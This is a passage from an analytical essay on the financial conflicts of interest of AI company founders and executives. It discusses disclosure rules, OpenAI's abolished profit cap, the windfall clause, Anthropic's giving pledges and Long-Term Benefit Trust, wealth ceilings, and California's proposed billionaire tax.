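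Nobody has established that Altman broke a law or a company rule. The jury in Musk's lawsuit decided only that Musk had sued too late, and the SEC declined to comment on the letter. The inquiries also have a political side, since all ten attorneys general are Republicans and Comer supported the cost-cutting effort of Musk, who competes with OpenAI. But Altman confirmed the largest of his holdings under oath.

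Neither Comer's committee nor the SEC appears to have published any findings since. OpenAI sent the SEC a draft prospectus in June, but a draft can stay confidential until shortly before a listing (ABC News, *OpenAI files confidential SEC paperwork for IPO*, 2026). A July commentary in Fortune (2026) argued that the SEC must make sure investors understand the company's conflicts of interest. By September Altman had put off the listing (Garfinkle, *Sam Altman says OpenAI’s IPO window has been pushed to 2027*, 2026), which is now due in the first half of 2027 (EconoTimes, *OpenAI Delays IPO to First Half of 2027 as Fundraising Continues*, 2026). The public may have to wait until then for OpenAI's own account of its dealings with Helion.

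### Officials and medical researchers

Senior American officials have had to publish their finances since 1978. Every year they list their assets in broad ranges, up to "over $50 million", and they must report share trades within 45 days. It is also a crime for people in the executive branch, apart from the president and vice-president, to take part in a matter that affects their own financial interests. An exemption lets them work on a matter involving a listed company if they own no more than $15,000 of its stock, while Altman's stake in Helion is worth 110,000 times that amount.

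Members of Congress have to disclose their investments, but this criminal law does not cover their votes. Many of them still own and trade shares in industries they regulate, even though newspapers regularly report on it, so publicity alone has evidently not been enough to stop them.

Medical researchers with federal health funding must tell their university about any related financial interest above $5,000, and about any shares at all in a private company. The university decides whether the interest could bias the research. If so, it can appoint an independent monitor, take the researcher off the study or require them to sell the shares. Anyone who asks about the conflict is entitled to an answer within five working days.

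The leaders of AI companies might object that they don't hold public office or live on public grants, and that their private investors can ask whatever they like before investing. This is a fair reply to someone who wants to protect investors, but it doesn't help the people who would bear the risk of a catastrophe, who have no contract with the company and no chance to ask.

Medicine also offers the best argument for publishing the information. Journals make researchers say who paid for a study, which allowed Andreas Lundh and colleagues to compare thousands of drug and device studies in *Industry Sponsorship and Research Outcome* (2017). Manufacturer-funded studies reported favourable results 27% more often than others. If AI companies had to record what each decision-maker stood to gain from a release, researchers could eventually make the same comparison for safety decisions. But the result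 shows the limits of disclosure, because the bias persisted after years of it.

### Experiments in which disclosure backfired

Daylian Cain, George Loewenstein and Don Moore (2005), in *The Dirt on Coming Clean*, found that disclosure could make advice worse. They asked 147 students to act as either estimators or advisers. The estimators guessed how much money was in each of six jars of coins, which they saw only briefly and from a distance. The advisers could examine the jars closely, and each sent an estimator a suggested value.

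Estimators always earned more for accurate guesses. Some advisers also earned more when their estimator was accurate, but others earned more when the estimator guessed too high. Half of the estimators with one of these conflicted advisers learned how the adviser was paid. The table gives the averages per jar.

| | Adviser paid for accuracy | Conflict kept secret | Conflict disclosed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
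| Adviser's suggestion | $16.48 | $20.16 | $24.16 |
| Estimator's guess | $14.21 | $16.81 | $18.14 |
| Difference | $2.27 | $3.35 | $6.02 |

Estimators trusted the advice less once they knew about the conflict of interest, and discounted it by an extra $2.67. But the advisers had raised their suggestions by $4, so the estimates still rose by $1.33. Disclosure increased the advisers' earnings and reduced the estimators'.

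Cain and colleagues offer two explanations. Advisers may have felt that disclosing their interest gave them permission to exaggerate, or they may have expected estimators to discount the advice and exaggerated to compensate. Either could happen in AI. The head of a company might tell a congressional committee about a $20 billion stake and then feel free to describe the company's models as safer than they are, while the legislators, who can't examine the models themselves, discount the claims too little.

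Later studies found that the effect depends on the circumstances. Cain and colleagues replicated it in 2011, using house prices instead of jars. Huseyn Ismayilov and Jan Potters used a different game in *Disclosing Advisor's Interests Neither Hurts nor Helps* (2013) and found no significant effect. Bryan Church and Xi Kuang reported in 2009 that disclosure reduced bias when the people receiving the advice could pay to punish a dishonest adviser. Sunita Sah found in 2019 that disclosure could make advisers more honest in settings such as medicine, where professional norms put the client first.

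*Nothing to Declare* (2014), by Sah and Loewenstein, may be the most relevant study for AI companies. It found that advisers who could choose whether to have a conflict of interest were more likely to decline it if they would have to disclose it. Altman could have chosen not to invest $375 million in Helion while he ran a company that needed enormous amounts of electricity. A rule requiring him to publicly disclose such investments might have deterred him. A founder's stake in an AI company is much harder to avoid, since founders nearly always own part of what they start.

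The jars may also be a poor model for AI founders because the students learned something they could not have guessed, whereas everybody already knows that the founders of Anthropic are rich. If being open about their wealth gives the founders permission to exaggerate, they probably have it already. Publishing a more exact figure would change little, though disclosing a stake that nobody knew about could matter a lot.

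Each estimator in the experiment also had to use the information on their own. A company's directors can do more than discount what an executive tells them. They can get a second opinion, exclude the executive from the discussion, or refuse the deal, as OpenAI did with the $500 million. This is a reason to disclose financial interests to the board first and in the most detail.

### Privacy and unchanged incentives

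Publishing people's wealth can put them in danger. In January 2025, kidnappers in France seized David Balland, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency company Ledger, and cut off one of his fingers while demanding a ransom. Some leaders of AI companies already receive threats, and disclosure could endanger their families too. But newspapers print estimates of their fortunes every week, so an official figure would add little to the danger. A disclosure rule could also use broad ranges, as the forms for US officials do, and leave out addresses and children's names.

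The privacy argument is stronger for ordinary staff. An engineer with $10 million in shares has little control over the company and has probably received little press coverage. If the engineer helps decide whether a model is safe to release, the directors have a reason to know about the shares, but the public has little need to know who the engineer is. Norway protects privacy in another way. Anyone can look up a neighbour's income and wealth in the tax records, but since 2014 the tax office has given people the names of those who looked them up, and the number of searches has fallen sharply.

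The most serious limitation of disclosure is that it doesn't change what anyone stands to gain. Brockman still has the $30 billion he publicly disclosed. Officials and medical researchers face rules that require them to act on a known conflict, such as by stepping aside or selling the asset. An AI company could apply the same rules to outside investments. For example, Altman could have stayed out of every discussion of energy suppliers from the start, and OpenAI could still have bought electricity.

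Recusal works much less well for stakes in the company itself, because nearly everyone senior has one. If Anthropic's seven founders all withdrew from a decision about releasing a model, the directors elected by the trust would have to decide without the people who know the model best. The founders could instead take part and disclose how much they expected to gain from the release. If they expected it to raise the share price by 5%, Dario Amodei would tell the directors that he stood to gain about $1.1 billion.

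## Voluntary limits on gain: profit caps, pledges and trusts

Some AI companies and their founders have promised to limit what owners can earn or decide, and others have proposed stronger promises. The table shows what each arrangement limits and who could enforce it.

| Arrangement | What it limits | Who can enforce it | Position in December 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI's profit cap | Gains of investors and staff | The nonprofit's board, supervised by state attorneys general | Abolished in 2025 |
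| OpenAI Foundation's powers | Control | The Foundation's directors and the attorneys general | In force |
| Windfall clause | A company's profits | Whoever the contract names | No known signatory |
| Anthropic founders' 80% pledge | Founders' gains | Nobody | Mostly still to be paid |
| Anthropic Public Benefit Fund | Shareholders' gains | Anthropic's own board | Holds 5% of the shares |
| Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust | Control | The trustees | Can elect four of seven directors |

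### OpenAI's cap

In March 2019 OpenAI's nonprofit set up a company whose investors and employees could earn at most a fixed multiple of what they put in. The cap for the first investors was 100 times their money, and OpenAI expected to set lower caps for later ones. Anything above the caps would go to the nonprofit, which also controlled the company.

Suppose someone invested $10 million in OpenAI when it was worth $1 billion, and so owned 1% of it. Sales of new shares later reduced this to 0.5%. If OpenAI eventually paid out $852 billion, its 2026 valuation, an ordinary shareholder with 0.5% would get $4.26 billion. Under the cap, the investor would keep $1 billion and the nonprofit would get the other $3.26 billion.

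Such a high cap does little to discourage recklessness. Suppose an investor's whole fortune was that $10 million, their utility is logarithmic, and a catastrophe would reduce it by 5 units. They would accept a 55% chance of catastrophe for the $4.26 billion, and still a 48% chance for the $1 billion. The cap was more useful against lasting concentration of wealth, because it would have stopped investors' fortunes from growing indefinitely if AI took over much of the economy.

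OpenAI loosened the cap before abolishing it. The Economist reported in 2023 that the cap would rise by 20% a year from 2025, which would raise a cap of 100 times to more than 3,800 times within 20 years.

Investors then pressed for its removal. Those who put in $6.6 billion in October 2024 could ask for their money back if OpenAI did not restructure within two years. The Japanese investment group SoftBank could have cut its 2025 investment to $20 billion if the company had missed a deadline at the end of that year. Sam Altman gave a different reason in a letter to staff in May 2025. He wrote that the cap had made sense when one company seemed likely to dominate, but not "in a world of many great AGI companies". (AGI, artificial general intelligence, means roughly AI that can do most things people can.)

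Altman's reason is only partly convincing. If competition keeps profits low, investors will never reach their caps, so they have little reason to object to them. Their objections suggest they thought the caps might cost them money, though they may also have wanted ordinary shares because those are simpler to value and sell.

### What the nonprofit got instead

In December 2024 OpenAI proposed a structure in which the nonprofit would no longer control the company. Former employees and others objected, and OpenAI also had to satisfy the attorneys general of California and Delaware, who supervise charities' assets. OpenAI gave up its plan to end the nonprofit's control, and in October 2025 it turned the company into a public benefit corporation with ordinary shares and no profit cap.

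| Owner | Stake in October 2025 | Value at $500 billion | Value of the same stake at $852 billion |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI Foundation (the nonprofit) | 26% | $130 billion | $222 billion |
| Microsoft | about 27% | $135 billion | $230 billion |
| Staff, former staff and other investors | 47% | $235 billion | $400 billion |

Microsoft also got rights to use OpenAI's models until 2032. *As Anthropic Goes Public* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) still puts the Foundation's stake at 26%, but new investors have probably diluted both that stake and Microsoft's, since other estimates value the Foundation's holding at closer to $200 billion.

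Whether the nonprofit got a good deal depends on how much OpenAI eventually pays out. The total of the old caps isn't public, but suppose it was $1 trillion. The nonprofit would have received nothing from the first $1 trillion OpenAI paid out and everything after that. It now has 26% of the shares, so it receives part of every dollar. It does better under the new arrangement if OpenAI pays out less than about $1.35 trillion. But if OpenAI paid out $10 trillion, the kind of outcome the caps were meant for, the nonprofit would get $2.6 trillion instead of $9 trillion. The nonprofit also has a warrant, a right to receive more shares if the share price has risen more than tenfold after 15 years, but OpenAI has not said how many.

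The Foundation kept more power over decisions than over money. It can appoint and remove all of the company's directors. Under a memorandum with California's attorney general, the Foundation's Safety and Security Committee can also stop the release of a model, even one that meets the company's safety thresholds.

The Foundation may be reluctant to use these powers, because many of its directors also sit on the company's board. Ellen Aprill, a scholar of nonprofit law whom Stokel-Walker quotes, thinks the settlement is stronger than earlier proposals but says of people in that position that "it's hard not to be dazzled by the potential for profits". OpenAI has tried to reduce this problem. The committee's chair, Zico Kolter, serves only on the Foundation's board, and the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano, who joined that board in September 2026, attends the company's board without a vote.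 Still, Altman or someone he designates ordinarily decides whether a model is safe enough to release, and the committee has to step in to reverse that decision.

OpenAI could also ask the attorneys general to modify the 2025 agreement. A legal scholar told Fortune (2026) that he wouldn't be surprised if it did so, if the structure made it hard to list at a good price. The attorneys general could refuse, which makes this limit stronger than a promise OpenAI could cancel on its own.

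### The windfall clause

A windfall clause is a company's promise to give away a rising share of its profits if they become extremely large. Cullen O'Keefe and five colleagues proposed it in *The Windfall Clause* (2020). They measured profits against world economic output so that the clause would apply only to a company with unprecedented profits.

The illustrative brackets work like those of an income tax. A company owes nothing on profits up to 0.1% of world output, 1% on the portion between 0.1% and 1% of output, 20% on the portion between 1% and 10%, and 50% on anything above that. These brackets assume world output of $120 trillion a year.

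| Annual profit | Part of world output | Amount owed | Part of profit |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| $120 billion | 0.1% | nothing | 0% |
| $1.2 trillion | 1% | $10.8 billion | 0.9% |
| $2.4 trillion | 2% | $250.8 billion | 10.5% |
| $12 trillion | 10% | $2.17 trillion | 18% |

The company with $2.4 trillion pays nothing on the first $120 billion, 1% on the next $1.08 trillion ($10.8 billion), and 20% on the last $1.2 trillion ($240 billion).

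These brackets would not affect today's AI fortunes. Even the yearly profit of $65 billion that would justify Anthropic's current value is below the first threshold. The clause also depends on reported profit, which can be a poor guide to how much owners gain. Anthropic's founders became much richer while the company reported a huge net loss.

O'Keefe and his colleagues argue that directors can promise away future profits without failing their shareholders, because Delaware law allows companies to give to charity and courts usually uphold gifts of a reasonable size. In 1969, a Delaware court allowed a company to give away about $528,000 over a shareholder's objection. Courts also generally defer to directors who are informed and have no conflict of interest. A windfall is unlikely when the company signs, so the promise costs little on average, and it may immediately win goodwill from staff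 and governments. Directors of a public benefit corporation have an even stronger defence because their duties are wider.

To make the promise binding, the company could sign a contract with a foundation that would receive the money and could sue if it didn't arrive. Enforcement would still be hardest when the company owed the most. A company earning a tenth of the world's output could afford to fight in court for decades, move to a friendlier country, or spend its revenue on expansion so that it never reported the profit. The clause also wouldn't change who runs the company, which would still be enormously powerful after it had paid.

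O'Keefe and his colleagues hoped companies would find it easier to agree early, because nobody yet knew which of them would win. If every leading company signed, each would also have less reason to fear a rival's victory, because some of the winner's profits would go to everyone. But no AI company is known to have signed, and the field now has clear leaders, which have more to lose by signing.

### Anthropic's pledges

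The founders' pledge to give away 80% of their Anthropic stock was worth $112 billion at the offering price, according to an Associated Press estimate in *'Voluntary, revocable'* (Canelakes, 2026). The prospectus calls the pledges "voluntary, revocable expressions" of intent and doesn't specify the timing, size or recipients of individual gifts. *Anthropic's founders' 80% giving pledge could be worth nearly $80 billion* (Sataua, 2026) adds that the founders could give through charities, private foundations or donor-advised funds.

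It is too early to say whether the founders will keep their word. Their shares are restricted for up to a year after the listing, although the restrictions on some may end after about six months. Dario Amodei can't take back the shares he has already put into donor-advised funds, but they are only about 2% of his holding.

About half of Anthropic's staff have also pledged shares to charity through a matching programme. The company adds three shares for every share that longer-serving employees give and one for every share that newer staff give, so a $1 million gift from a longer-serving employee sends $4 million to charity. TechCrunch estimated that, at $95 a share, employees had pledged $23 billion and the company would add $53 billion.

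The company's shareholders pay for that match, because new shares reduce everyone else's portion of the company. Weinberg highlights this cost in *Anthropic’s Big Charity Bill for Shareholders*. It falls partly on the founders, but mostly on investors and staff who donate nothing.

Anthropic also set up its Public Benefit Fund in October 2026, with shares worth about $78 billion at the 4 December share price. According to Anthropic's *Investing in the public benefit* (2026), the board may add 2% more of the company's shares for every 50% rise in its value above a baseline. TechCrunch reported that the baseline is the $83 offering price, so the first addition would become possible at $124.50 a share.

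This rising share resembles a windfall clause. If Anthropic's value grew twentyfold, to the $30 trillion in Amodei's scenario, it would have gone through seven successive 50% increases. The fund could then receive another 14% of the shares, bringing its total to 19%. This contribution would be much larger than O'Keefe's brackets would require at first, because it would be based on the company's whole value and not only on exceptional yearly profits.

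But each addition is optional, and the fund belongs entirely to Anthropic. The company chose this form over a charity so that it could switch between kinds of giving, such as grants to nonprofits or payments to people who lose their jobs. It has ruled out using the fund's shares for lobbying or political gifts. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Leaves Governance Open in 5% Share Fund Plan Ahead of IPO* (2026) pointed out that the company had not disclosed who would oversee the fund. By late November Anthropic had promised to give details in the coming months but had announced no timetable for spending the money, and until it spends some, setting the shares aside costs it very little.

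Anthropic says that the pledges and the fund commit roughly 20% of its shares to public benefit. The published figures add up to nearly that: 5% in the fund, 8% from the founders, and 4% to 5% from staff and matching. The founders' 8% is the largest part and the easiest to take back.

### Who can overrule whom at Anthropic

The Long-Term Benefit Trust limits control of the company. It has seats for five trustees with no financial stake in the company, who choose their own successors and elect four of its seven directors through a special Class T share. In October, one seat was vacant, and the four trustees were the former central banker Ben Bernanke, the national security expert Richard Fontaine, the physicist Christopher Stubbs and Neil Shah, who works in global health.

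*Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) explains that the trustees have no authority over daily management or strategy. They can choose directors, who could replace Amodei or stop a release. Kevin Frazier, a law scholar whom Stokel-Walker interviewed, found no explicit rule in the prospectus that a decision about releasing a dangerous model must go to the board.

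The founders' Class F share carries 50.1% of the votes, which they use to elect the other three directors. Lichtenberg reports that if most of the founders can't agree, the share's votes follow those of the public shareholders. A founder must keep 2% of their stock to retain a say, and even that is worth about $440 million at the December price.

On paper, the Trust's four directors outvote the founders' three. But the board's nominating committee can reject the trustees' choice for one of the four seats and let employees vote on it, according to 凤凰网's *Anthropic上市在即* (2026), a Chinese report based on TechCrunch's coverage. The committee can do the same if the trustees try to remove that director without alleging misconduct. Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president and co-founder, sits on the committee, according to KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?* (2026).

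If the committee used this power, the trustees would be sure of only three seats, the same number as the founders. The remaining seat could depend on employees, many of whom the listing made rich. The employees might side with the trustees, since many joined because they care about safety. Still, it is odd to use disinterested trustees to protect a company from financial pressure and then let people with so much money at stake settle the closest disputes. This fits Mowshowitz's conclusion that the founders and employees together can overrule the Trust.

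In late October the trustees had chosen only three of the board's six members. According to *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026), the chief executive could break a tie under the charter then in force. Until the trustees filled the vacant fourth seat, their directors could not outvote the others.

Stockholders may be able to abolish the Trust. *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023), written for the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance by the lawyers who designed the Trust, explained that a supermajority of stockholders could check the trustees, and that the majority required would grow over time. A paper that Fortune described in June 2026 still treated this as a way for investors to end the arrangement. The company's charter contains no such power, so loops infers that it is in the trust agreement, which Anthropic has not published. Outsiders therefore can't tell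 how large the majority must be after the listing, or whether the founders' 50.1% counts towards it. If it does, investors couldn't remove the Trust without the founders' votes, but the founders would start with half the votes they needed to remove it themselves.

*Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* criticized this secrecy long before the listing and argued that Anthropic had not shown the Trust could do anything stockholders disliked. That criticism is now weaker in one respect, because public stockholders have so few votes, but people who want a check on the founders have more reason to worry than before.

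Anthropic's answer in the prospectus is that the founders are "distinctly equipped to be stewards of our mission". Founder control can protect safety from investors who want faster returns, but not from the founders' own financial interest. According to the prospectus, once the founders' voting group has included fewer than three founders for 90 days, the Class F share disappears and the board moves to staggered three-year terms, which make a takeover harder. Mowshowitz expects the Trust to run Anthropic from then on, but thinks it looks more like a body for good corporate governance than one for AI safety.

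Only shareholders can sue the directors of a Delaware public benefit corporation for failing to balance profit with its purpose, and in a listed company they need at least $2 million of stock or 2% of the shares. An outsider harmed by one of Anthropic's models could sue over the injury, but could not sue the directors for neglecting humanity's long-term benefit.

### Promises that can be taken back

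A limit is weak if the people it binds can remove it. They are most likely to want to remove it when it starts to cost them a lot, as happened with OpenAI's investors. Anthropic's founders could similarly decide in 2030 that their money would do more good in another AI company than in a charity.

The record of earlier pledges isn't encouraging. In 2010, Bill Gates, Melinda French Gates and Warren Buffett started the Giving Pledge, in which billionaires promise to give away most of their wealth. Fore reports that critics complain most signers have not yet done so. In 2025 the Institute for Policy Studies, a left-wing research group, found that among the original American signers still alive, only John and Laura Arnold had fulfilled the pledge. The others haven't broken the pledge, since they may still give in their wills, but many have gained wealth faster than they have given it away.

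Donors who want to bind themselves can give early. Chuck Feeney, who made his fortune from duty-free shops, transferred nearly all of his share of the business to a foundation in 1984, while the business was still growing. The foundation gave away about $8 billion, and Feeney lived in a rented flat with about $2 million. Anthropic's founders could likewise give away 80% of their stock once the restrictions end. They might reasonably want to wait until they know which causes need the money, but they could put the shares into an independent foundation first and choose the causes later. This would also greatly reduce their financial interest in the share price, whereas a revocable promise does so only if they mean to keep it.

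Even an irrevocable limit on gain does not settle who controls the company, and formal control can fail too. OpenAI's nonprofit board had the legal power to dismiss Altman in 2023, but it gave way under pressure from staff and investors. Anthropic's trustees could face the same pressure if the directors they appointed dismissed Amodei, and the employees would have far more money at stake than OpenAI's did. The Trust's designers called it a "modest experiment", and no public conflict between its trustees and the founders has yet tested it.

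### Capital and talent

A profit cap can deter investors even if it looks generous. Suppose a new company has a 1% chance of returning 400 times an investor's money and a 99% chance of returning nothing. On average, the investor gets back four times the investment. With a cap of 100 times, the average falls to what the investor put in, so there is no financial reason to take the risk.

OpenAI's experience suggests this is a real problem, but only at a very large scale. Microsoft invested $1 billion in 2019 and reportedly another $10 billion in 2023, both under capped terms, and OpenAI hired many of the world's best AI researchers in those years. Investors demanded that OpenAI remove the cap when it wanted tens of billions. Defenders of the restructuring can argue that a capped OpenAI would have fallen behind rivals without caps, and that 26% of a leading company is worth more to a charity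 than all the surplus of a failed one. Someone who thinks AI is advancing too fast might welcome less investment, but one company's cap mostly moves the money to its competitors.

Investors seem to mind limits on control much less. They paid a record sum for Anthropic shares whose owners, according to its prospectus, "generally will not be able to affect the outcome" of any vote. They may have learned from other companies that votes matter little to their returns. Lichtenberg cites Jay Ritter's figures on American technology listings since 1980. Over their first three years, companies with more than one class of share beat comparable stocks by about 19 percentage points, while those with a single class trailed them by 2.4 points. This may only show that the most promising founders can demand extra votes. Even so, a company could probably give a truly independent trust much more power without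 losing its investors, as long as it left their returns alone.

Generous giving may even help with recruitment. Anthropic's matching programme lets an employee who cares about malaria or AI safety send that cause up to four times what they give up, which no ordinary salary can offer. But it also gives these employees a charitable reason to want a high share price.

### Who chooses where the money goes

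In *Just Giving* (2018), the political philosopher Rob Reich objects to large-scale philanthropy even when donors keep their promises, arguing that a big gift is an exercise of power. Voters can remove a minister who spends public money badly, and customers can leave a bad company, but nobody can vote out a foundation, and the organisations that depend on its grants rarely criticise it. The donor can also set the foundation's purpose permanently.

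The public also pays for part of these donations. An Anthropic founder who sold $1 billion of stock would owe about $238 million in federal tax, because the founder paid almost nothing for the shares. A founder who donates the same stock to charity avoids that tax and may deduct some of the gift from other income. The charity gets the full $1 billion, but the government loses at least $238 million that elected politicians could have spent.

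Reich would keep foundations because he thinks they can justify their privileges by funding slow, risky experiments whose results governments can later adopt or reject. Companies find such experiments unprofitable, and the benefits are too distant for politicians. Much AI safety research would qualify, since it may take years to produce results and commercial funders may not like its findings. It would be harder to defend a donor who used $16 billion, the value of one founder's pledge at the offering price, to decide how a whole country should support people without work.

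Amodei replies that wealthy people have an obligation to help. He finds it sad that many of them, especially in technology, have adopted a "cynical and nihilistic attitude" that philanthropy is bound to be fraudulent or useless. This answers people who think giving does no good, but Reich objects that even a gift that does a great deal of good lets one person decide what counts as good for everyone else. Amodei's support for a progressive tax does more to address this objection, because a legislature would decide how to spend the money.

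Donors can also let other people decide where their money goes. In 2024 the Austrian heiress Marlene Engelhorn let 50 residents of Austria, selected to represent the population, decide what to do with €25 million of her inheritance. They met over several weekends and divided it among 77 organisations. The Public Benefit Fund could use a similar panel. It could also send people equal payments, since Anthropic has said it may consider direct distributions. Either would give the company less power over the recipients than if its executives chose the grants.

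The founders would keep their votes even if they gave away the money, though they could give up the votes too. If five of the seven founders left the voting group, the Class F share would disappear 90 days later, and public shareholders would elect the three directors the founders now choose.

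## Limits set by law: taxes, public ownership and ceilings on wealth

Founders cannot cancel a tax as they can a pledge. A law can also apply to investors and staff who made no pledge. Who it affects depends on what it taxes, limits or places under public ownership.

| What the law acts on | How it would work | Who would pay |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Personal wealth | The state takes a percentage of each rich person's net worth, or everything above a ceiling | Founders and other very rich shareholders |
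| Company profits | AI companies pay a higher rate on unusually large profits | All their shareholders, including pension savers |
| AI use | Companies pay a tax on chips, or on the tokens their models process | AI companies and, through higher prices, their customers |
| Ownership | A public wealth fund holds shares in AI companies and pays citizens a dividend | Existing shareholders, or taxpayers if the state buys the shares |
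| Access | Everyone gets an allowance of computing power to use or sell | Whoever funds the allowance |

An ordinary income tax misses most of a founder's gain because it applies only to pay, dividends and shares the founder has sold. In November 2026, voters in Washington state upheld a 9.9% tax on household income above $1 million, according to ABC News' *A California billionaire tax proposal faced a major setback* (2026). A founder there with a salary of $1.4 million and $20 billion in unsold shares would owe $39,600 under this tax. A tax on company profits can also miss a founder's gain, since a company with a net loss, like Anthropic in the first half of 2026, would probably owe nothing even if its founders became very rich.

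A company would owe a token tax from its first sale, whether or not it made a profit. At GPT-5's original price of $1.25 per million input tokens, a 10% tax would be 12.5 cents per million, and customers would probably pay part of it.

A public wealth fund needs very large holdings to replace anyone's wages. Suppose the American government owned the shares in Anthropic's Public Benefit Fund, worth about $78 billion. If the shares returned 4% a year, every American would get about $9 annually.

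### Robeyns's case for a ceiling

The philosopher Ingrid Robeyns named limitarianism and set out two arguments for it in *Having Too Much* (2017). In her book *Limitarianism* (2024), she suggests that a country with good public services should aim for nobody to have more than about €10 million. She presents this as a goal for wages, inheritance and taxes together, and does not want governments to immediately confiscate everything above that amount.

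Her argument from unmet needs has three premises:

1. Beyond some level of wealth, more money does nothing important for its owner's life.
2. Other people have urgent needs that this money could meet.
3. Meeting urgent needs matters more than letting someone keep money that does nothing important for them.

If all three are true, nobody should keep the surplus. The argument depends on facts that could change, and it would no longer apply if AI made everyone comfortable. It also supports the tax rate that raises the most money, which is probably below 100%, since people have little reason to build up taxable wealth if the state takes all of it.

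Robeyns's democratic argument would still apply in a world without poverty:

1. Citizens of a democracy should have roughly equal political influence.
2. Rich people can turn money into influence.
3. Spending the surplus on politics costs them nothing they would miss.
4. Rules about campaign money cannot stop this, because rich people also own media, know politicians personally and can threaten to move their investments.

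This argument supports a ceiling on wealth even if the ceiling raises no revenue. The fourth premise is the easiest to dispute, since many democracies limit campaign spending much more strictly than the United States does. But such limits would not have stopped Elon Musk from buying Twitter.

A founder might hold $20 billion in voting shares, live on a salary and never sell. The needs argument applies fairly well here, because the founder could sell shares to a pension fund and spend the cash on vaccines. The company would lose no money, since only the owner of the shares would change. But the premise that the surplus does nothing for the founder is doubtful, because the votes let them steer a company they care about.

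The democratic argument fits this founder's power better, but a ceiling in dollars measures wealth rather than control. The controlling share at Anthropic could add almost nothing to the founders' measured wealth. Robeyns's ceiling would still remove their votes, but only because Anthropic's own rules require each founder to keep 2% of their stock to have a say. For a $20 billion stake, that is $400 million, about 40 times what she would allow. A government worried about control could limit special voting rights directly, for instance by making them expire after ten years.

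### Taxes and the appetite for risk

A ceiling on wealth could also reduce the financial incentive to gamble with other people's lives, which most wealth taxes would barely affect. For example, the owner with logarithmic utility would accept a 40% risk of catastrophe to turn $1 billion into $30 billion. A 5% wealth tax takes the same fraction of the fortune whether or not it grows, so success still multiplies the owner's wealth by 30 and the highest risk the owner would accept stays the same.

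| Rule | Fortune after success | Highest acceptable risk of catastrophe |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No tax | $30 billion | 40% |
| Wealth tax of 5% | $28.5 billion | 40% |
| Tax of 90% on the gain above $1 billion | $3.9 billion | 21% |
| Ceiling of $2 billion | $2 billion | 12% |
| Ceiling of $1 billion | $1 billion | 0% |

The formula includes only money, and an owner who wanted fame or victory over a rival would still take risks under even the lowest ceiling. That ceiling would also remove the financial reward for useful and harmless work. Still, a modest tax would change little, which matters for people who support wealth taxes mainly because they fear reckless founders.

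### California's billionaire tax

In late 2025 SEIU-UHW, a union of Californian healthcare workers, proposed a one-time 5% tax on the wealth of the state's billionaires, which became Proposition 40 on the November 2026 ballot. The union wanted to replace federal money that Congress had cut from Medi-Cal, the state's health insurance for people on low incomes. Ninety per cent of the revenue would have gone to health care, which gave the union an interest of its own, and most of the rest to education and food aid.

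The tax covered people who lived in California on 1 January 2026 and had more than $1 billion at the end of that year. It applied to their worldwide assets, except directly owned property and most pensions. The California Budget & Policy Center explains that the rate rose gradually for fortunes between $1 billion and $1.1 billion. Someone with $1 billion would have owed nothing, while someone with $1.1 billion would have owed $55 million, more than half of the additional $100 million. The residence date was deliberately early, and billionaires had about five weeks to move after the union published the final text on 26 November 2025.

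*California Billionaires* (Boll, Saez and Zucman, 2026) makes the economic case for the tax. Saez also advised the union, without pay. The paper estimates that the state's 250 known billionaires had a combined wealth of $2.3 trillion in July 2026 and paid about 0.2% of it each year in state income tax. Larry Page and Sergey Brin paid no Californian income tax on their Google wealth in 2019, 2020 or 2023, because they sold no shares and received no pay or dividends. Each man's portion of the company's profits over those three years totaled about $10 billion.

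### The bill for a founder with $20 billion

Under the rules in the California Secretary of State's *Text of Proposed Laws*, listed shares counted at their market price on 31 December 2026. A founder who lived in California on the cut-off date and had $20 billion in shares of a newly listed company would have owed $1 billion in 2027, including on any shares they could not yet sell.

The founder could have paid $200 million a year for five years, with a yearly charge of 7.5% on the unpaid balance. The charges would have been $60 million, $45 million, $30 million and $15 million, for a total bill of $1.15 billion.

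Each Anthropic founder got $280 million from the offering, of which about $176 million would remain after federal and state tax on the gain, at 23.8% and 13.3%. That is slightly less than the first instalment, so a founder might have needed a small loan until the sale restrictions ended. Over five years, each founder would have had to sell about $1.8 billion of shares, or 9% of the stake, to cover the bill and the income tax on the sales. A founder could afford this, though a fall in the share price would have made it harder. If the price had halved after 31 December, the founder would have owed the same $1 billion on a stake of $10 billion.

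The measure let people defer the tax only if they owed more than all their listed assets were worth. Our founder would not have qualified, but someone like Greg Brockman, with about $30 billion in a private company, might have. Instead of paying $1.5 billion, such a person could have agreed to give the state 5% of whatever they later took out of the company. California would have received nothing if the company failed and $4.5 billion if the stake tripled in value. Deferral is a sensible answer to the objection that nobody knows what a private AI company is worth, and it seems odd to have denied it to founders who could not sell their listed shares.

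For private companies, the default valuation was book value plus 7.5 times average yearly profit, with losses counted as zero. This formula would have valued a company like OpenAI at a small fraction of its market price. The drafters therefore set a minimum based on any share sale in the previous two years, unless the owner had strong evidence that the sale price was too high.

Pledges to charity reduced the tax owed only if the charity could enforce them and the donor had made them by 15 October 2025. The pledges of Anthropic's founders were revocable, so they would not have counted. A founder with $20 billion who gave away 80% of it and paid $1 billion in tax would have lost a quarter of the $4 billion they meant to keep.

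### Taxing votes by accident

One clause of California's proposed wealth tax presumed that a person's ownership share of a business was at least as large as their share of the votes. The clause did not apply to publicly traded assets, but Walczak, in *Yes, the California Wealth Tax Could Tax Voting Interests*, argues that it could still apply to founders of listed companies, because shares with extra votes do not trade on an exchange and become ordinary shares when the founder sells them. Fox (2026), in *Proposed Billionaire Tax Exposes Dual-Share Racket*, points out that on this reading Brin could have faced a rate far above 5%.

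If Anthropic's seven founders divided the 50.1% of votes equally, the state could have treated each as owning 7.2% of the company. At the offering price, that would have meant a bill of about $3.9 billion instead of $1 billion.

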